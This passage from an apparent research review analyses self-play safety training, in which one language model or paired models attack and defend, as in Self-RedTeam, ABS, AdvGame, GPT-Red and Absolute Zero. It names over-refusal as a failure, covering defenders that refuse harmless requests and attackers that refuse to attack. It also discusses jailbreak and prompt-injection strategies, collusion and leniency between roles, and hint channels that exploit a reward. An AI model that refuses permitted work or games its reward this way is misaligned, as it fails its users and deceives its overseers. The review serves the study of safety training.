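The loss in general ability is mostly in chat and instruction following, while knowledge scores barely change. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's replies with those of a strong reference model, Qwen2.5-7B's win rate falls from 33.4% to 20.7% after self-play, and SFT brings it back to 34.9%. But SFT also raises the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on that model from 31.8% to 48.9%.

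### Attack variety as evidence about leniency

The attacker-only baseline trains the attacker against a fixed defender. At first, its attacks covered many subjects and styles, but they converged on a few patterns during training. Given 1,000 different seeds, the attacker kept returning to the same ideas, such as disinformation campaigns, even when the seed was about something else.

Self-play kept the attacks varied. Liu and colleagues report 17.8% more diversity than in the attacker-only run, measured by the distance between the attacks' sentence embeddings. (The first version of the paper gave 21.8%.) Most of that gap seems to come from the attacker-only run losing variety, because self-play raised the diversity score only 4.1% above that of the untrained abliterated model, from 0.832 to 0.866.

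To check that this reflected different strategies and not just wording, Liu and colleagues took about 250 attacks from each method near the end of training, using the same seeds. GPT-4o assigned each attack to one of 35 known jailbreak strategies. In the attacker-only run, 86.3% of attacks used the same strategy, wrapping the request in a detailed story or context. In self-play, the most common strategy, at 29.8%, was playing down the request with milder language. Context followed at 27.6%, implied harm at 24.4%, moral justification at 10.7% and coded language at 6.7%.

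The entropy H of these shares was 0.90 bits for attacker-only training and 2.20 bits for self-play. A mix of 2^H equally common strategies would have the same entropy, which is 1.9 strategies for attacker-only training and 4.6 for self-play. The gap also appeared without SFT (0.90 against 2.08 bits) and for harmless seeds alone (1.71 against 2.29 bits). Self-play's attacks were more varied, but five strategies still accounted for nearly all of them.

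This is weak evidence against leniency, because the variety of attacks doesn't show how strong they are. The attacker-only run kept a high success rate while repeating one strategy, and an attacker could also write many kinds of weak attack. The comparison also changes whether the defender adapts, not whether the roles share weights. Even a separate defender model would make repetition less effective by adapting, so the result is better evidence about distributional coupling than about gradient coupling.

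Training the defender alongside the attacker also does not guarantee varied attacks. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, attacks became less varied even though the defender was learning too. In the first version of the Self-RedTeam experiments, self-play without hidden reasoning produced the least varied attacks of any run, including the attacker-only one. This contradicts the Self-RedTeam paper's later conclusion that co-evolution, rather than any particular component of training, drives diversity.

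The defender's improvement on outside jailbreaks is better evidence. The self-play attacks must have been hard enough to teach the defender something that a fixed set of attacks did not, although the extra samples may explain some of the difference. The attacker's falling success during training is weak evidence either way, because either a stronger defender or a weaker attacker would cause it.

The clearest sign of a weaker attacker is that it sometimes refused to attack. Liu and colleagues sampled between 3,000 and 5,000 attacks for each model from the second half of training and had another model look for refusals:

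| Model | Attacker outputs that were refusals |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusals removed | 7.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.04% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.11% |

They attribute this to shared weights, through which refusal can carry over into the attacker's role, and to Llama's existing tendency to refuse too much. The 7.2% is more informative because that model started with most of its refusals edited out, and some seem to have returned during training. The attacker's own rewards are unlikely to have taught this, since a refusal on a harmful seed both fails the intent check and gives the defender an easy win. Gradient coupling from defender training is therefore the most likely cause, but without a refusal rate for the untrained model, it is unclear how much refusal was there from the start.

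In one run, the attacker began refusing at around step 200 and even declined to rewrite a harmless history question. That run's defender gave in to 26.2% of WildJailbreak attacks, compared with 33.2% in a similar run without attacker refusals, but it also answered fewer harmless requests (80.8% compared with 84.4%). These differences would fit a general rise in refusal across both roles, but both are smaller than one standard deviation across the eight checkpoints tested, so they may be due to chance.

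This is not collusion, because the attacker loses reward whenever it refuses. The leak depends heavily on the starting model. Qwen's attackers almost never refused, although they could still have become weaker in less visible ways.

### Which safeguards the experiments tested

Harmless seeds and the k part of the reward discourage the defender from refusing everything. No experiment removed them, so their contribution is unknown. Over-refusal can be severe. In Liu and colleagues' tests, latent adversarial training, which trains one model to resist disturbances in its internal activations, cut the success of WildJailbreak attacks on Llama to 13.8%, about the same as self-play. But the model then answered only 0.4% of the ordinary harmless requests in XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal, compared with 97.2% after self-play. Latent adversarial training has no second role, so neither collusion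 nor coupling between roles can explain this over-refusal.

The intent check is meant to stop the attacker from replacing a difficult seed with an easier one. But it compares only the harmful or harmless label, so the attacker can turn one harmful request into an unrelated one and still pass. This may explain how the attacker-only run drifted towards disinformation whatever the seed. By the end of that run, even the label matched in only about half of the attacks. Since half the seeds are harmless, an attacker that made every request harmful would match half the time. Liu and colleagues interpret the drop as the attacker giving up the intent reward to win more often, which suggests that the check is too weak on its own when the defender never changes.

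The format reward keeps the private reasoning separate from the public answer. The closest test of this reward removed the reasoning along with its format, so it doesn't isolate the reward's effect. Without the reasoning template, only 2.4% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B, but the model answered just 52.8% of the harmless requests. Qwen2.5-7B still answered 95.2%. Reasoning therefore seems to protect Llama from a partly degenerate solution, in which it refuses many harmless requests, while Qwen avoids this solution without reasoning.

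The drift penalty should make it harder for the model to learn nonsense that fools the judge or a private code between the roles. It doesn't rule out either, and no run omits the penalty. Liu and colleagues tested the effects of SFT and hidden reasoning by removing them, and trained each role alone, but they didn't remove any single reward term or train Self-RedTeam with two separate networks.

### Safety Self-Play

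Safety Self-Play, the system in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, has fewer safeguards than Self-RedTeam. It trains on 5,000 harmful goals and no harmless requests, and a refusal earns the defender the full reward, so a defender that refused everything would score perfectly. After training, the models refused 24–25% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench, another over-refusal benchmark. That is lower than the 28–36% for the four other defences in the comparison, but the paper gives no rate for the undefended models.

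The system's main addition is experience replay, which returns to past failures. If the attacker's reward is below 0.5, the goal goes into one pool; if the defender's is, the attack prompt goes into another. The two rewards add up to 1, so every episode that isn't an exact tie is a failure for one role and enters one of the pools. The priority for replaying an item is

(1 − r) + √2 · √(ln N / (n + 1))

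where r is its latest reward, n is how often the system has replayed it, and N is the number of items in the pool. The first term favours hard cases and the second favours neglected ones. After each replay, the system updates r and removes the item if its reward has reached 0.5.

In practice the second term dominates. The judge gives whole-number scores, so items in a pool can only have a reward of 0 or 0.25, and the first term differs by at most 0.25 between items. The pools settle at about 80 items, and at that size the first replay of an item lowers its second term by 0.87. The system will therefore always choose an item it has never replayed over one it has replayed, no matter how hard the replayed item is.

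Replay lowered the jailbreak success rate. On Qwen2.5-7B, six types of jailbreak succeeded 1.3–3.0% of the time with the full system, 4.3–5.8% without replay, and 3.5–4.8% when items were chosen from the pools at random.

The paper tests the finished attacker on other models but doesn't track attack strength during training. The attacker succeeded on 59.0% of HarmBench goals against GPT-4o, 31.5% against Claude 3.5 and 83.5% against Vicuna-7B. On all six target models, its success rate was within 1.5 points of the rate for Jailbreak-R1, a dedicated attacker trained with an explicit reward for diversity. This is more direct evidence against leniency than the variety of Self-RedTeam's attacks, because an attacker that had lost its skill would do badly against any model. But the attacker could still use weaker attacks only against its own defender, and without the untrained model's success rate,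 we can't tell whether training made it stronger or weaker.

The way the paper writes its objective would actually teach leniency if someone implemented it carelessly. It adds λ times the attacker's reward to the defender's reward, where λ is a weight. Because the two rewards add up to 1, the total is

1 + (λ − 1) × attacker's reward

If λ were below 1 and the training code assigned this total to both texts, the attacker would learn to fail. The attacker's success against other models suggests that the code assigns each role its own reward.

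Without replay, the two roles' rewards mirror each other and fluctuate around 0.5, which the paper attributes to each role forgetting how to handle earlier opponents. With replay, both rewards rise. The paper takes this as improvement beyond a purely zero-sum contest, but each episode is still zero-sum, so the two averages can rise together only if they cover different episodes. Replay probably causes this difference, because each role returns to its own failures, which start with low rewards and leave the pool once the model solves them. Two separate models with replay could produce the same curves.

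*Be Your Own Red Teamer* also includes an experiment missing from Self-RedTeam, a comparison of the shared model with separate attacker and defender models. The shared model resisted attacks better in all 24 combinations of four models and six jailbreak types. On Qwen2.5-7B, attacks succeeded 1.3–3.0% of the time with shared weights and 4.9–7.1% with separate models. This counts against the idea that sharing ruins the defender, but it doesn't explain why sharing helped. The shared network trains on both roles' outputs, so it may have received more updates. It may also have refused more often, which can't be ruled out because the paper doesn't report over-refusal for the separate models. The paper doesn't compare the two attackers either, so sharing may have weakened the attacks. La Malfa and colleagues reached a different conclusion when they later gave each role its own adapter.

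## Separate weights for attacker and defender: Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, AdvGame and GPT-Red

La Malfa and colleagues show that Self-RedTeam's idealised game has a useless solution in which the defender always refuses. They also argue that a network playing both roles stops putting real pressure on itself. As a remedy, they propose Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS), which gives the attacker and the defender separate LoRA adapters on one frozen base model. The adapters can only help with the second problem, because always refusing is a solution whether or not the two players share weights.

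### Why always refusing can be an equilibrium

In the game used in the proof, the defender earns −1 for an unsafe reply, at least 0 for a safe reply and exactly 0 for a refusal. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's. Always refusing is an equilibrium when the attacker sends only prompts on which no safe reply earns the defender more than 0.

The same attacker is also in equilibrium with an "oracle" defender, which declines harmful requests and answers harmless ones as helpfully as possible. The defender's payoff is exactly 0 in both equilibria, because every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game has the same value, although La Malfa and colleagues describe the two as the lowest and highest payoffs the defender can get. The two defenders behave differently only on harmless prompts, which the attacker never sends.

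The paper also considers attackers that stay close to a reference attacker, as measured by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two attackers' probabilities for each prompt. If that distance is at most δ, the defender's expected reward changes by at most 2δ. This explains why a defender might be slow to stop refusing. If 5% of the prompts are harmless and a helpful answer gets a reward of at most 1, a defender that refuses everything loses at most 0.05 per episode on average.

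Self-RedTeam includes harmless seeds and penalizes refusing them, which removes this solution in practice. The proof therefore applies to Self-RedTeam's theorem but not to the trained system.

*Reflections and Fragments*, which shares authors with both the Self-RedTeam and ABS papers, extends the result to conversations of several turns. In its safety game, the defender scores −1 for a harmful conversation and 0 for any other, including a helpful one. If a conversation of only refusals is never harmful, a defender that always refuses gets the highest possible score against any attacker. The paper instead proposes choosing the defender with the highest worst-case helpfulness among those that never allow a harmful conversation.

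### The self-consistency argument

The second problem La Malfa and colleagues describe is self-consistency, in which a shared network learns to avoid attacks it already resists instead of discovering fundamentally stronger ones. Their argument depends on how the two roles' gradients align. But they define the objectives as exact negatives, so those gradients would always be opposite. The argument makes sense only for role-wise gradients, which can point in any direction. The algebra doesn't determine whether these agree or conflict, so their alignment has to be measured.

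The argument also treats attacker and defender as the same policy. According to a footnote, leaving out the role prompts loses no generality. That is true of the equilibrium proof, where the players are separate anyway, but not of this argument, because a single network needs the role prompts to behave differently in each role.

### One adapter for each role

LoRA keeps an existing weight matrix W fixed and trains a small correction to it:

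W + BA

B and A are thin matrices, and their shared inner dimension is the rank of the adapter. A higher rank allows a more complex correction but needs more parameters. In ABS, adapters of rank 32 add about 100 million parameters to the 3B model and 250 million to the 14B model.

The model uses the attacker's adapter when it writes an attack and the defender's adapter when it replies. La Malfa and colleagues adapted Self-RedTeam's training code and kept its role prompts, seeds and WildGuard judge, but each role's reward updates only its own adapter, so a defender step leaves the attacker unchanged. To first order, that step raises the defender's objective J_D by η|∇J_D|², where the gradient is with respect to the defender's adapter alone. Separate adapters also allow separate learning rates, and the defender's was three times the attacker's.

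Both adapters still rely on the same frozen model, so the two roles start with the same knowledge and word associations, and an attacker built on a cautious base model may still refuse to attack. Using separate adapters only stops defender training from making the attacker more cautious.

### Stronger attackers, mixed results for defenders

La Malfa and colleagues compared the trained attackers by having each one rewrite the same 100 harmful requests. They sent the rewritten requests to the untrained base model and to the defender trained by the rival method. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each reply gave substantive harmful help.

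| Attacker | Target | Success at 3B | Success at 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Base model | 18% | 9% |
| ABS | Base model | 35% | 24% |
| Self-RedTeam | ABS defender | 6% | 6% |
| ABS | Self-RedTeam defender | 17% | 18% |

The samples are small, but luck with the prompts is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If we treat the two sets of attacks as independent, the gaps for attacks on the base model, with 95% margins of error, are about 17 ± 12 points at 3B and 15 ± 10 at 7B. Each rate comes from a single trained checkpoint and a single judge, so these margins don't cover variation between training runs or mistakes by the judge. ABS attacks were roughly three to four times as long as Self-RedTeam's at these sizes, so a judge that was sensitive to length could have distorted the comparison.

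La Malfa and colleagues conclude from the cross-play results that Self-RedTeam's defender is much more permissive, but the attacker also changes between those two rows and probably accounts for most of the gap. We can roughly separate the two effects by assuming that attacker strength and defender weakness multiply. Against the same base model, the ABS attacker succeeded 1.9 times as often as Self-RedTeam's at 3B and 2.7 times as often at 7B. The cross-play ratios are 2.8 and 3.0. Dividing these by the attacker ratios leaves a factor of about 1.5 for the defenders at 3B and 1.1 at 7B. Some cells have just six successes, so neither factor is clearly different from 1.

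At 3B, some of the gap has little to do with attack skill. GPT-5.4 also compared the attacks qualitatively and reported that the 3B Self-RedTeam attacker often wrote general advice about rewriting instead of a usable prompt. Only 9.3% of its outputs contained the marked reasoning block that its training was supposed to reward, compared with 99.2% at 7B. This looks more like a small model that had stopped following the format than an attacker making its attacks easier for the defender. The 7B result is better evidence because that attacker usually wrote coherent prompts.

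The two methods' attacks differed more in length than in variety. Self-BLEU, which measures phrase overlap within a set of texts, was 0.785 for Self-RedTeam and 0.714 for ABS at 3B, and 0.670 and 0.646 at 7B. Sentence-embedding similarity was also close, with the ABS attacks slightly more alike at 3B. The paper identifies length and varied wording as key reasons for the success of ABS attacks, but it didn't vary either one separately.

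The defenders' results on standard benchmarks are less favourable to ABS. Each cell below gives, in percent, the success rates of WildJailbreak and HarmBench jailbreaks, in that order, and then the share of XSTest's harmless requests that the model answered.

| Model | Untrained | Self-RedTeam | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 94.9 / 24.1 / 96.0 | 88.5 / 15.6 / 93.2 | 72.1 / 8.8 / 95.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.7 / 23.4 / 91.2 | 72.6 / 15.6 / 88.8 | 75.6 / 15.6 / 88.4 |
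| Qwen2.5-14B | 84.5 / 11.9 / 98.4 | 66.1 / 5.6 / 96.8 | 70.6 / 9.3 / 96.8 |

ABS beat Self-RedTeam at 3B on all seven of the paper's measures of how the models handle harmful requests. At 7B each method won three and they tied on one, and at 14B Self-RedTeam won five. ABS's advantage disappears in the larger models, which would be odd if sharing weights badly weakened the defender. A larger network may have more room to keep the roles apart, but full fine-tuning may instead do more damage to a small model. On a test of everyday reasoning, Self-RedTeam's 3B model fell from 69.9% to 50.3%, while the ABS model stayed at 70.0%.

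The paper also attributes Self-RedTeam's refusals of harmless requests to gradient collisions, but its results don't show a clear difference between ABS and Self-RedTeam at 7B or 14B. In one table, the 7B ABS model scores 91.5% on XSTest's harmless requests, above both the base model and Self-RedTeam. In the main results, it scores 88.4%, slightly below Self-RedTeam.

A bigger problem is that Self-RedTeam looks much weaker here than in its developers' tests. The developers found that WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 31.8% of the time against the 7B self-play model, or 48.9% with SFT, whereas La Malfa and colleagues measured 72.6%. The two papers are much closer on the untrained model, at 86.4% and 89.7%. La Malfa and colleagues used the benchmark toolkit's standard prompts, so the model may have answered without the reasoning template it was trained with, or they may have tested a different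 checkpoint. In either case, ABS's 75.6% is worse than both figures Self-RedTeam's developers reported.

### Unstable adapters and a missing control

Separate weights did not make training stable. With rank 32, the 7B defender improved on the base model at step 50 but had collapsed by step 100. It then answered only 3.2% of XSTest's harmless requests, and 100% of WildJailbreak attacks were counted as successful. La Malfa and colleagues describe a typical collapse in which the model writes only exclamation marks. This degenerate outcome benefits neither role, and it occurred even though the roles shared no trainable weights.

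The headline result also depends on the choice of checkpoint. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded between 72.1% and 94.7% of the time across the paper's four 3B checkpoints, and the headline figure is the lowest, 72.1%. If La Malfa and colleagues chose that checkpoint using the same benchmarks, the comparison favours ABS.

The experiments also change two things at once. Self-RedTeam fine-tunes all of its weights and shares them between the roles, while ABS trains a separate adapter for each role. Adapters tend to keep a model closer to its starting point, which could preserve fluent writing and general knowledge even if both roles shared one adapter. None of the runs includes the obvious control, a single adapter trained in both roles with the same code, rank and number of steps. Two fully fine-tuned models, one for each role, would be another useful control.

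*Be Your Own Red Teamer* compared one shared model with separate models, and the shared defender resisted attacks better in every combination tested. That comparison also had gaps, but it is closer to the control that ABS lacks. Together, the two papers provide no consistent evidence that sharing weights makes a defender worse. The evidence that sharing weakens the attacker is somewhat stronger, but it comes only from the ABS comparison.

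### Measuring the conflict between the gradients

*Reflections and Fragments* directly measures whether training the attacker and defender pushes their shared weights in different directions. The experiment used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 250 harmful goals and 250 harmless prompts. For each episode, the researchers computed the gradient that training would apply for each role, based on that role's own text and reward, and then took the cosine between the two gradients.

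| Model and weights compared | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model in both roles, shared weights | −0.00998 | −0.00663 |
| Trained adapters, gradients in the shared base weights | −0.00505 | −0.00738 |
| Trained adapters, gradients in each role's own adapter | −0.00012 | −0.00005 |

In the middle row, the trained adapters generated the text, but the researchers computed the update the shared base weights would have received if they had not been frozen.

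The conflict in the shared weights is very small but probably real. Two unrelated gradients of this size would typically have a cosine of about 0.003 in either direction, so a single episode is weak evidence. The paper's z-scores use this single-episode scale, which is why the average cosine of −0.00505 has a z-score of only −1.04. The average is over 249 episodes, so it is much more precise, and its 95% interval of −0.00734 to −0.00276 excludes zero. In the untrained model, 66% of the episodes with harmful prompts had a negative cosine, and adding the two roles' updates cancelled about 0.9% of their combined squared length.

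The near-zero values for the adapters provide little information. They come from comparing each weight in one adapter with the weight at the same position in the other, and weights at the same position needn't have the same function. The two updates can't interfere with each other in any case, because they change different weights.

Two further measurements help explain where the negative cosine comes from. When the researchers removed the rewards and simply made each role's text more likely, the cosine rose to +0.05935. When they used only the final verdict as the reward, it was −0.05685 on harmful prompts, almost the same size with the opposite sign. A short calculation shows why. In one episode, the attacker's gradient is its advantage times s_A, and the defender's is its advantage times s_D, where s_A and s_D are the gradients of the log-probabilities of their texts. If the two advantages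 have opposite signs,

cos(g_A, g_D) = −cos(s_A, s_D)

The attacker's and defender's texts overlap slightly in how they affect the weights, and opposing rewards make that overlap negative. The paper attributes the result to optimization conflict rather than to similarity between the texts, but the result depends on both. The main measurement is smaller because the training method also rewards progress at each turn, so the two roles' rewards are no longer simply opposed.

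None of this establishes that the roles conflict in an actual training update, which averages over many episodes. The coupling term g_A·g_D is the dot product of two average gradients. Estimating it requires comparing the attacker's gradient in one episode with the defender's in an independent episode. The paper reports this comparison as a control, with an average cosine of +0.00095 for harmful prompts.

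A batch of n episodes has n pairs from the same episode and n(n − 1) pairs from different episodes. If all the gradients have similar lengths, the positive different-episode pairs outweigh the negative same-episode pairs once the batch has 12 or more episodes. The two averaged updates would then be unrelated or slightly aligned, although the different-episode value of +0.00095 is so small that its sign may not mean much. The paper presents the control as proof that the conflict is specific to each episode. That is a reason to expect less coupling, because such conflicts mostly average out across a batch.

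Some parts of the network might still matter more than this average suggests. The cosine reached −0.034 in one component of the model's linear-attention layers, compared with −0.0024 in the attention keys. But every training run in the paper uses separate adapters, so the paper doesn't show whether the measured conflict would weaken an attacker trained on shared weights.

### What separate adapters leave in place

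*Reflections and Fragments* points out that separate adapters do not remove distributional coupling, because the attacker still shapes the conversations the defender learns from.

The paper proves that a small enough step along the defender's gradient improves its score against a fixed attacker. If the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved, the improvement from a step of size η is at least

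η|∇J_D|²(1 − Lη/2)

This is positive when η is below 2/L. The result assumes the attacker stays fixed during the step, so it does not guarantee progress when both roles learn at once. It also does not establish whether training reaches an equilibrium or produces a defender that handles unfamiliar attacks.

One of the experiments compares attacker and defender strength better than the ABS tournament does. The researchers tested all four combinations of trained and untrained attacker and defender on 1,040 harmful goals, using their strongest Qwen checkpoint. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

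| | Untrained defender | Trained defender |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker | 18.6% | 8.2% |
| Trained attacker | 23.5% | 10.9% |

Both the attacker and the defender improved. Training raised the attacker's success rate by 26% against the untrained defender and by 33% against its own training partner. If the attacker had learned to attack its partner less effectively, it should have gained less against that partner, so these results show no sign that it did. About half of the evaluation goals came from AdvBench, though, and most of those had also appeared in training. Training also raised the defender's refusal rate on harmless requests from 2.1% to 7.4%.

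The rewards in this system discourage leniency but aren't strictly zero-sum. A judge labels an attack "defanged" if it never posed a real threat, which distinguishes a weak attack from a good defence. The two roles' rewards add up to −1.0 for a defanged attack, −0.3 for a refusal, 0 for a successful attack and +0.2 for a partial success. An attacker that stopped trying would produce the lowest total. Only partial success has a positive total, so the roles could in principle gain by settling for slightly harmful replies. But each role learns from its own reward, not the total, so training gives them no direct incentive to seek that outcome.

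### AdvGame: two models and a different reward

AdvGame uses two separate models instead of two adapters. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that shared weights can mix up the roles' objectives, let gradients leak between them and reduce the variety of attacks. For example, they say the attacker might refuse to write harmful prompts. They are less worried about sharing when one role sets problems and the other solves them, since those roles are meant to improve together.

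Their paper also makes a safety argument that doesn't depend on gradients, claiming in a footnote that a model which can write harmful attacks when prompted correctly must be unsafe as a defender. "Must" is too strong, because the same model may write an attack but refuse to answer it. Sharing a model does create a deployment risk, though, since a user who obtained the attacker's role prompt might get the model to write attacks. With separate models or adapters, the developer can release the defender without the attacker.

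Depending on the argument, refusal might spread from the defender to the attacker, or willingness to produce harm might spread from the attacker to the defender. Self-RedTeam's Llama runs show some evidence that refusal spread, but its Qwen attackers almost never refused.

Separate models can also start from different checkpoints. In its Llama experiments, AdvGame starts the attacker from a version of Llama with its refusals removed, because the ordinary safety-trained model refuses to attack. With a single shared network, both roles would have to start from the same model, and the adapters in ABS also share a starting model.

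AdvGame also changes the reward. The attacker receives a seed request and writes two versions of it, and the defender writes two replies to each. A language model then compares pairs of outputs instead of scoring each one. The defender should answer harmless seeds directly and helpfully, and respond to harmful ones with a "deflection", meaning safe information related to the request.

AdvGame rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful seed or deflects a harmless one, so the attacker has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. These preferences are not the exact reverse of the defender's. Paulus and colleagues point out that if they were, the attacker could win by making the defender write gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good deflection. A rewrite that changes the seed's meaning loses to one that preserves it.

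The two roles still oppose each other over whether to comply or deflect. They mainly share an interest in avoiding nonsense, which serves the purpose of the training. A game can therefore be non-zero-sum without giving the roles a useful way to collude.

One version of AdvGame trains both models with direct preference optimization (DPO). For a prompt x with preferred reply y_w and rejected reply y_l, the defender's loss is

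−log σ(β[log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))])

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen reference model, σ is the logistic function and β controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to the reference. Reducing this loss raises the ratio of the preferred reply's probability to the rejected reply's, measured against the same ratio under the reference model. The attacker uses the same formula with pairs of attacks. Because the loss compares the two outputs in each pair directly, neither role needs a separate reward baseline.

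AdvGame can also generate its training examples with a moving average of each model's recent weights, so each role's opponent changes more slowly. Paulus and colleagues report that this makes training much more stable than relying only on the newest model.

They also show that their idealised game has a unique equilibrium. The penalty for moving away from the reference model makes the attacker give every prompt some probability, so the defender has a best response to each one. This differs from the game in which harmless prompts never appear, so always refusing scores the same as the oracle. But the proof assumes that the probability of every output can vary independently, so it doesn't cover a neural network whose weights affect many outputs at once, let alone one that plays both roles.

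Paulus and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They report state-of-the-art safety on HarmBench and better resistance to strong adaptive attacks than earlier defended models. On Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame preserved or improved the model's usefulness while making it safer, and the trained attacker also worked against other models.

The comparison between AdvGame and Self-RedTeam does not isolate the effect of sharing weights, because the two systems also differ in their rewards, judges and training algorithms. Paulus and colleagues justify using separate models with an argument rather than an experiment. A direct test would keep AdvGame's recipe but train one model in both roles.

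MAGIC, which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2026, also separates the roles. La Malfa and colleagues describe it as training attacker and defender with full parameter updates to reduce conflicts between the two. A system like this, trained with Self-RedTeam's data, rewards and budget, could provide the missing comparison for ABS, because it and Self-RedTeam would both fine-tune all their weights.

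### GPT-Red: one attacker and many defenders

*GPT-Red* describes a much larger system that OpenAI built to find prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material such as a web page or file to take control of a model. OpenAI trained the attacker with about as much computation as some of its largest reinforcement learning runs. It calls this self-play, but the attacker trains against several separate defender models that learn at the same time. *Reflections and Fragments* describes self-play red-teaming as one model playing both roles and then cites GPT-Red as an example. This is misleading, because GPT-Red provides no evidence that sharing weights works at this scale.

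In each episode, the training system selects a task, a defender and a goal for the attacker. The attacker can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final attack. Attacks that break the rules, for example by changing material that a real attacker couldn't access, are rejected and get no reward. The defender continues its task with the attack in place. It has to both resist the attack and finish the user's task, so refusing to do anything is a poor strategy. The rewards are usually asymmetric, because the system checks the attacker's success and the defender's task separately.

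GPT-Red found working attacks against every model in the GPT-5 series up to GPT-5.5. It succeeded in more cases than human red-teamers did on scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition. OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, which the company described as its most robust model against prompt injections at the time.

Given these results, GPT-Red is unlikely to be lenient towards one particular partner. Training against many defenders works a little like cross-play, because a habit that suits only one partner will usually fail with the others. The attacker also succeeded against models and tasks outside its training, which is further evidence that it learned general skills.

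But we can't tell from GPT-Red how much of this came from separate weights. It also had many defenders, realistic tasks, far more computation and the chance to revise its attacks, any of which could have made it stronger. A shared model trained under the same conditions might have done worse, or nearly as well at a lower cost.

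## Absolute Zero: one model sets and solves its own coding tasks

The proposer and solver in Absolute Zero are only partly opposed, which makes collusion more plausible here than in a red-teaming game. Zhao and colleagues released the system in May 2025 and presented it at NeurIPS later that year.

### Three task types from one program

Every task comes from a Python program, an input, and the output the program returns for that input. The solver sees part of this triplet and has to supply the rest.

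| Task type | The proposer writes | The solver sees | The solver must give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | A program and an input | The program and the input | The output |
| Abduction | A program and an input | The program and the output | Any input that produces the output |
| Induction | Several inputs and a message, for an existing program | Half of the input-output pairs and the message | A program that also fits the hidden half |

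To write a deduction or abduction task, the model reads six earlier tasks and an instruction to produce something different. Python then runs the new program to get its output, so the proposer can't supply a wrong answer. The training code rejects the task if the program crashes, returns nothing, uses a forbidden module such as the random number generator, or gives a different output on a second run. Every valid task joins a buffer of examples for later rounds, even if it earns no reward. Zhao and colleagues started the process with only one program, a function that returns its input unchanged.

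The model makes eight attempts at each new task to estimate the solve rate s. It trains as a solver on a single separate attempt. Each training step combines 64 outputs from each of the six pairings of role and task type, and updates the shared weights on all of them together. Each pairing has its own baseline and standard deviation, so a deduction proposal's reward is compared only with those of other deduction proposals.

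### Whether easy tasks would pay

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The proposer earns

1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 if s = 0 or s = 1

With eight attempts, the highest possible reward is 7/8, for a task that the solver gets right once. But a task that hard will often produce eight failures and earn nothing. If the solver's true chance of success is q, the proposer's average reward is

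(1 − q) − (1 − q)⁸

This is highest, at about 0.65, when q is about 0.26, so the reward favours tasks that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time.

Suppose the two roles could collude to raise their combined reward. With equal weights, the total for a task is

s + (1 − s) = 1

The proposer's and solver's rewards add up to 1 unless the solver never gets the task right, in which case they add up to 0. An easier task therefore raises the solver's reward by exactly as much as it lowers the proposer's, and a solver that failed on purpose would lose exactly what the proposer gained. If the solver always gets the task right, it earns the full 1.

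This balance depends on counting the roles equally. If one proposal and eight attempts were added together, the total would be

8s + (1 − s) = 1 + 7s

The total is 7.125 for a task with a solve rate of 7/8 and only 1.875 for one with a solve rate of 1/8, so easy tasks would score much higher. A task that the solver always got right would score 8.

Absolute Zero's training rewards aren't perfectly balanced either, because a wrong but well-formatted answer earns −0.5 instead of 0. The solver's average reward is then 1.5s − 0.5, and the equal-weight total becomes 0.5 + 0.5s. The total is 0.94 at a solve rate of 7/8 and 0.56 at 1/8, so training on it would still favor easy tasks.

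Role-wise training doesn't reward the model for either total, because a proposal gets no credit for the solver's correct answers. Raising the solve rate from 1/8 to 7/8 cuts the proposer's reward from 0.875 to 0.125. Training on eight attempts per task instead of one might give the solver more influence over the shared weights, but it still wouldn't reward the proposer for the solver's success.

The formal objective in the paper is less safe than the algorithm. It adds λ times the solver's reward to the proposer's reward and maximises the sum over the shared weights. For tasks between the two extremes, that sum is

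(1 − s) + λs = 1 + (λ − 1)s

If a developer assigned this sum to both outputs, the model would learn to set easy tasks if λ were above 1 and to answer wrongly if λ were below 1. At exactly 1, it would have almost nothing to learn. The objective as written in *Be Your Own Red Teamer* has the same problem. Both systems avoid it by assigning credit to each role separately.

When a task is so hard that all eight attempts fail, neither role gets any reward. Making the task slightly easier then helps both roles, and is also what the developers want. Once some attempts succeed, the roles' interests diverge. Zhao and colleagues describe the rewards in their training logs as mildly adversarial, because one role's reward often falls when the other's rises. This assumes that Python filters and labels the tasks correctly, and self-play can collapse when those checks are weaker.

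### Hints and shortcuts in the tasks

The proposer can also help the solver by explaining the task. In induction, it writes a message for the solver. Its prompt forbids including the program itself, but no automatic check enforces this. In the other two task types, it can leave comments in the code. Zhao and colleagues noticed that comments sometimes spelled out what a program did, so they tried removing them to make the tasks harder, and performance dropped significantly. They suggest that the comments had been a communication channel, with hints that made some otherwise impossible tasks solvable.

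This is the closest thing to signalling in Absolute Zero, but the reward discourages the proposer from giving too much help. A hint that raises the solve rate from 0 to 1/8 raises the proposer's reward from 0 to 0.875. Any further help lowers the reward, which returns to 0 if every attempt succeeds. The comments were also readable descriptions rather than a private code, so two separate models could have used them just as well.

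Variables defined outside a program's main function sometimes revealed the answer. When Zhao and colleagues removed these variables, performance on the self-play tasks fell. They decided to leave them in, partly because they believe the solver still reasons its way to the answer and may learn from doing so. The drop is weak evidence for that belief, because a solver would do worse without leaked answers even if it had learned nothing from them. Comparing performance on outside benchmarks would be more useful.

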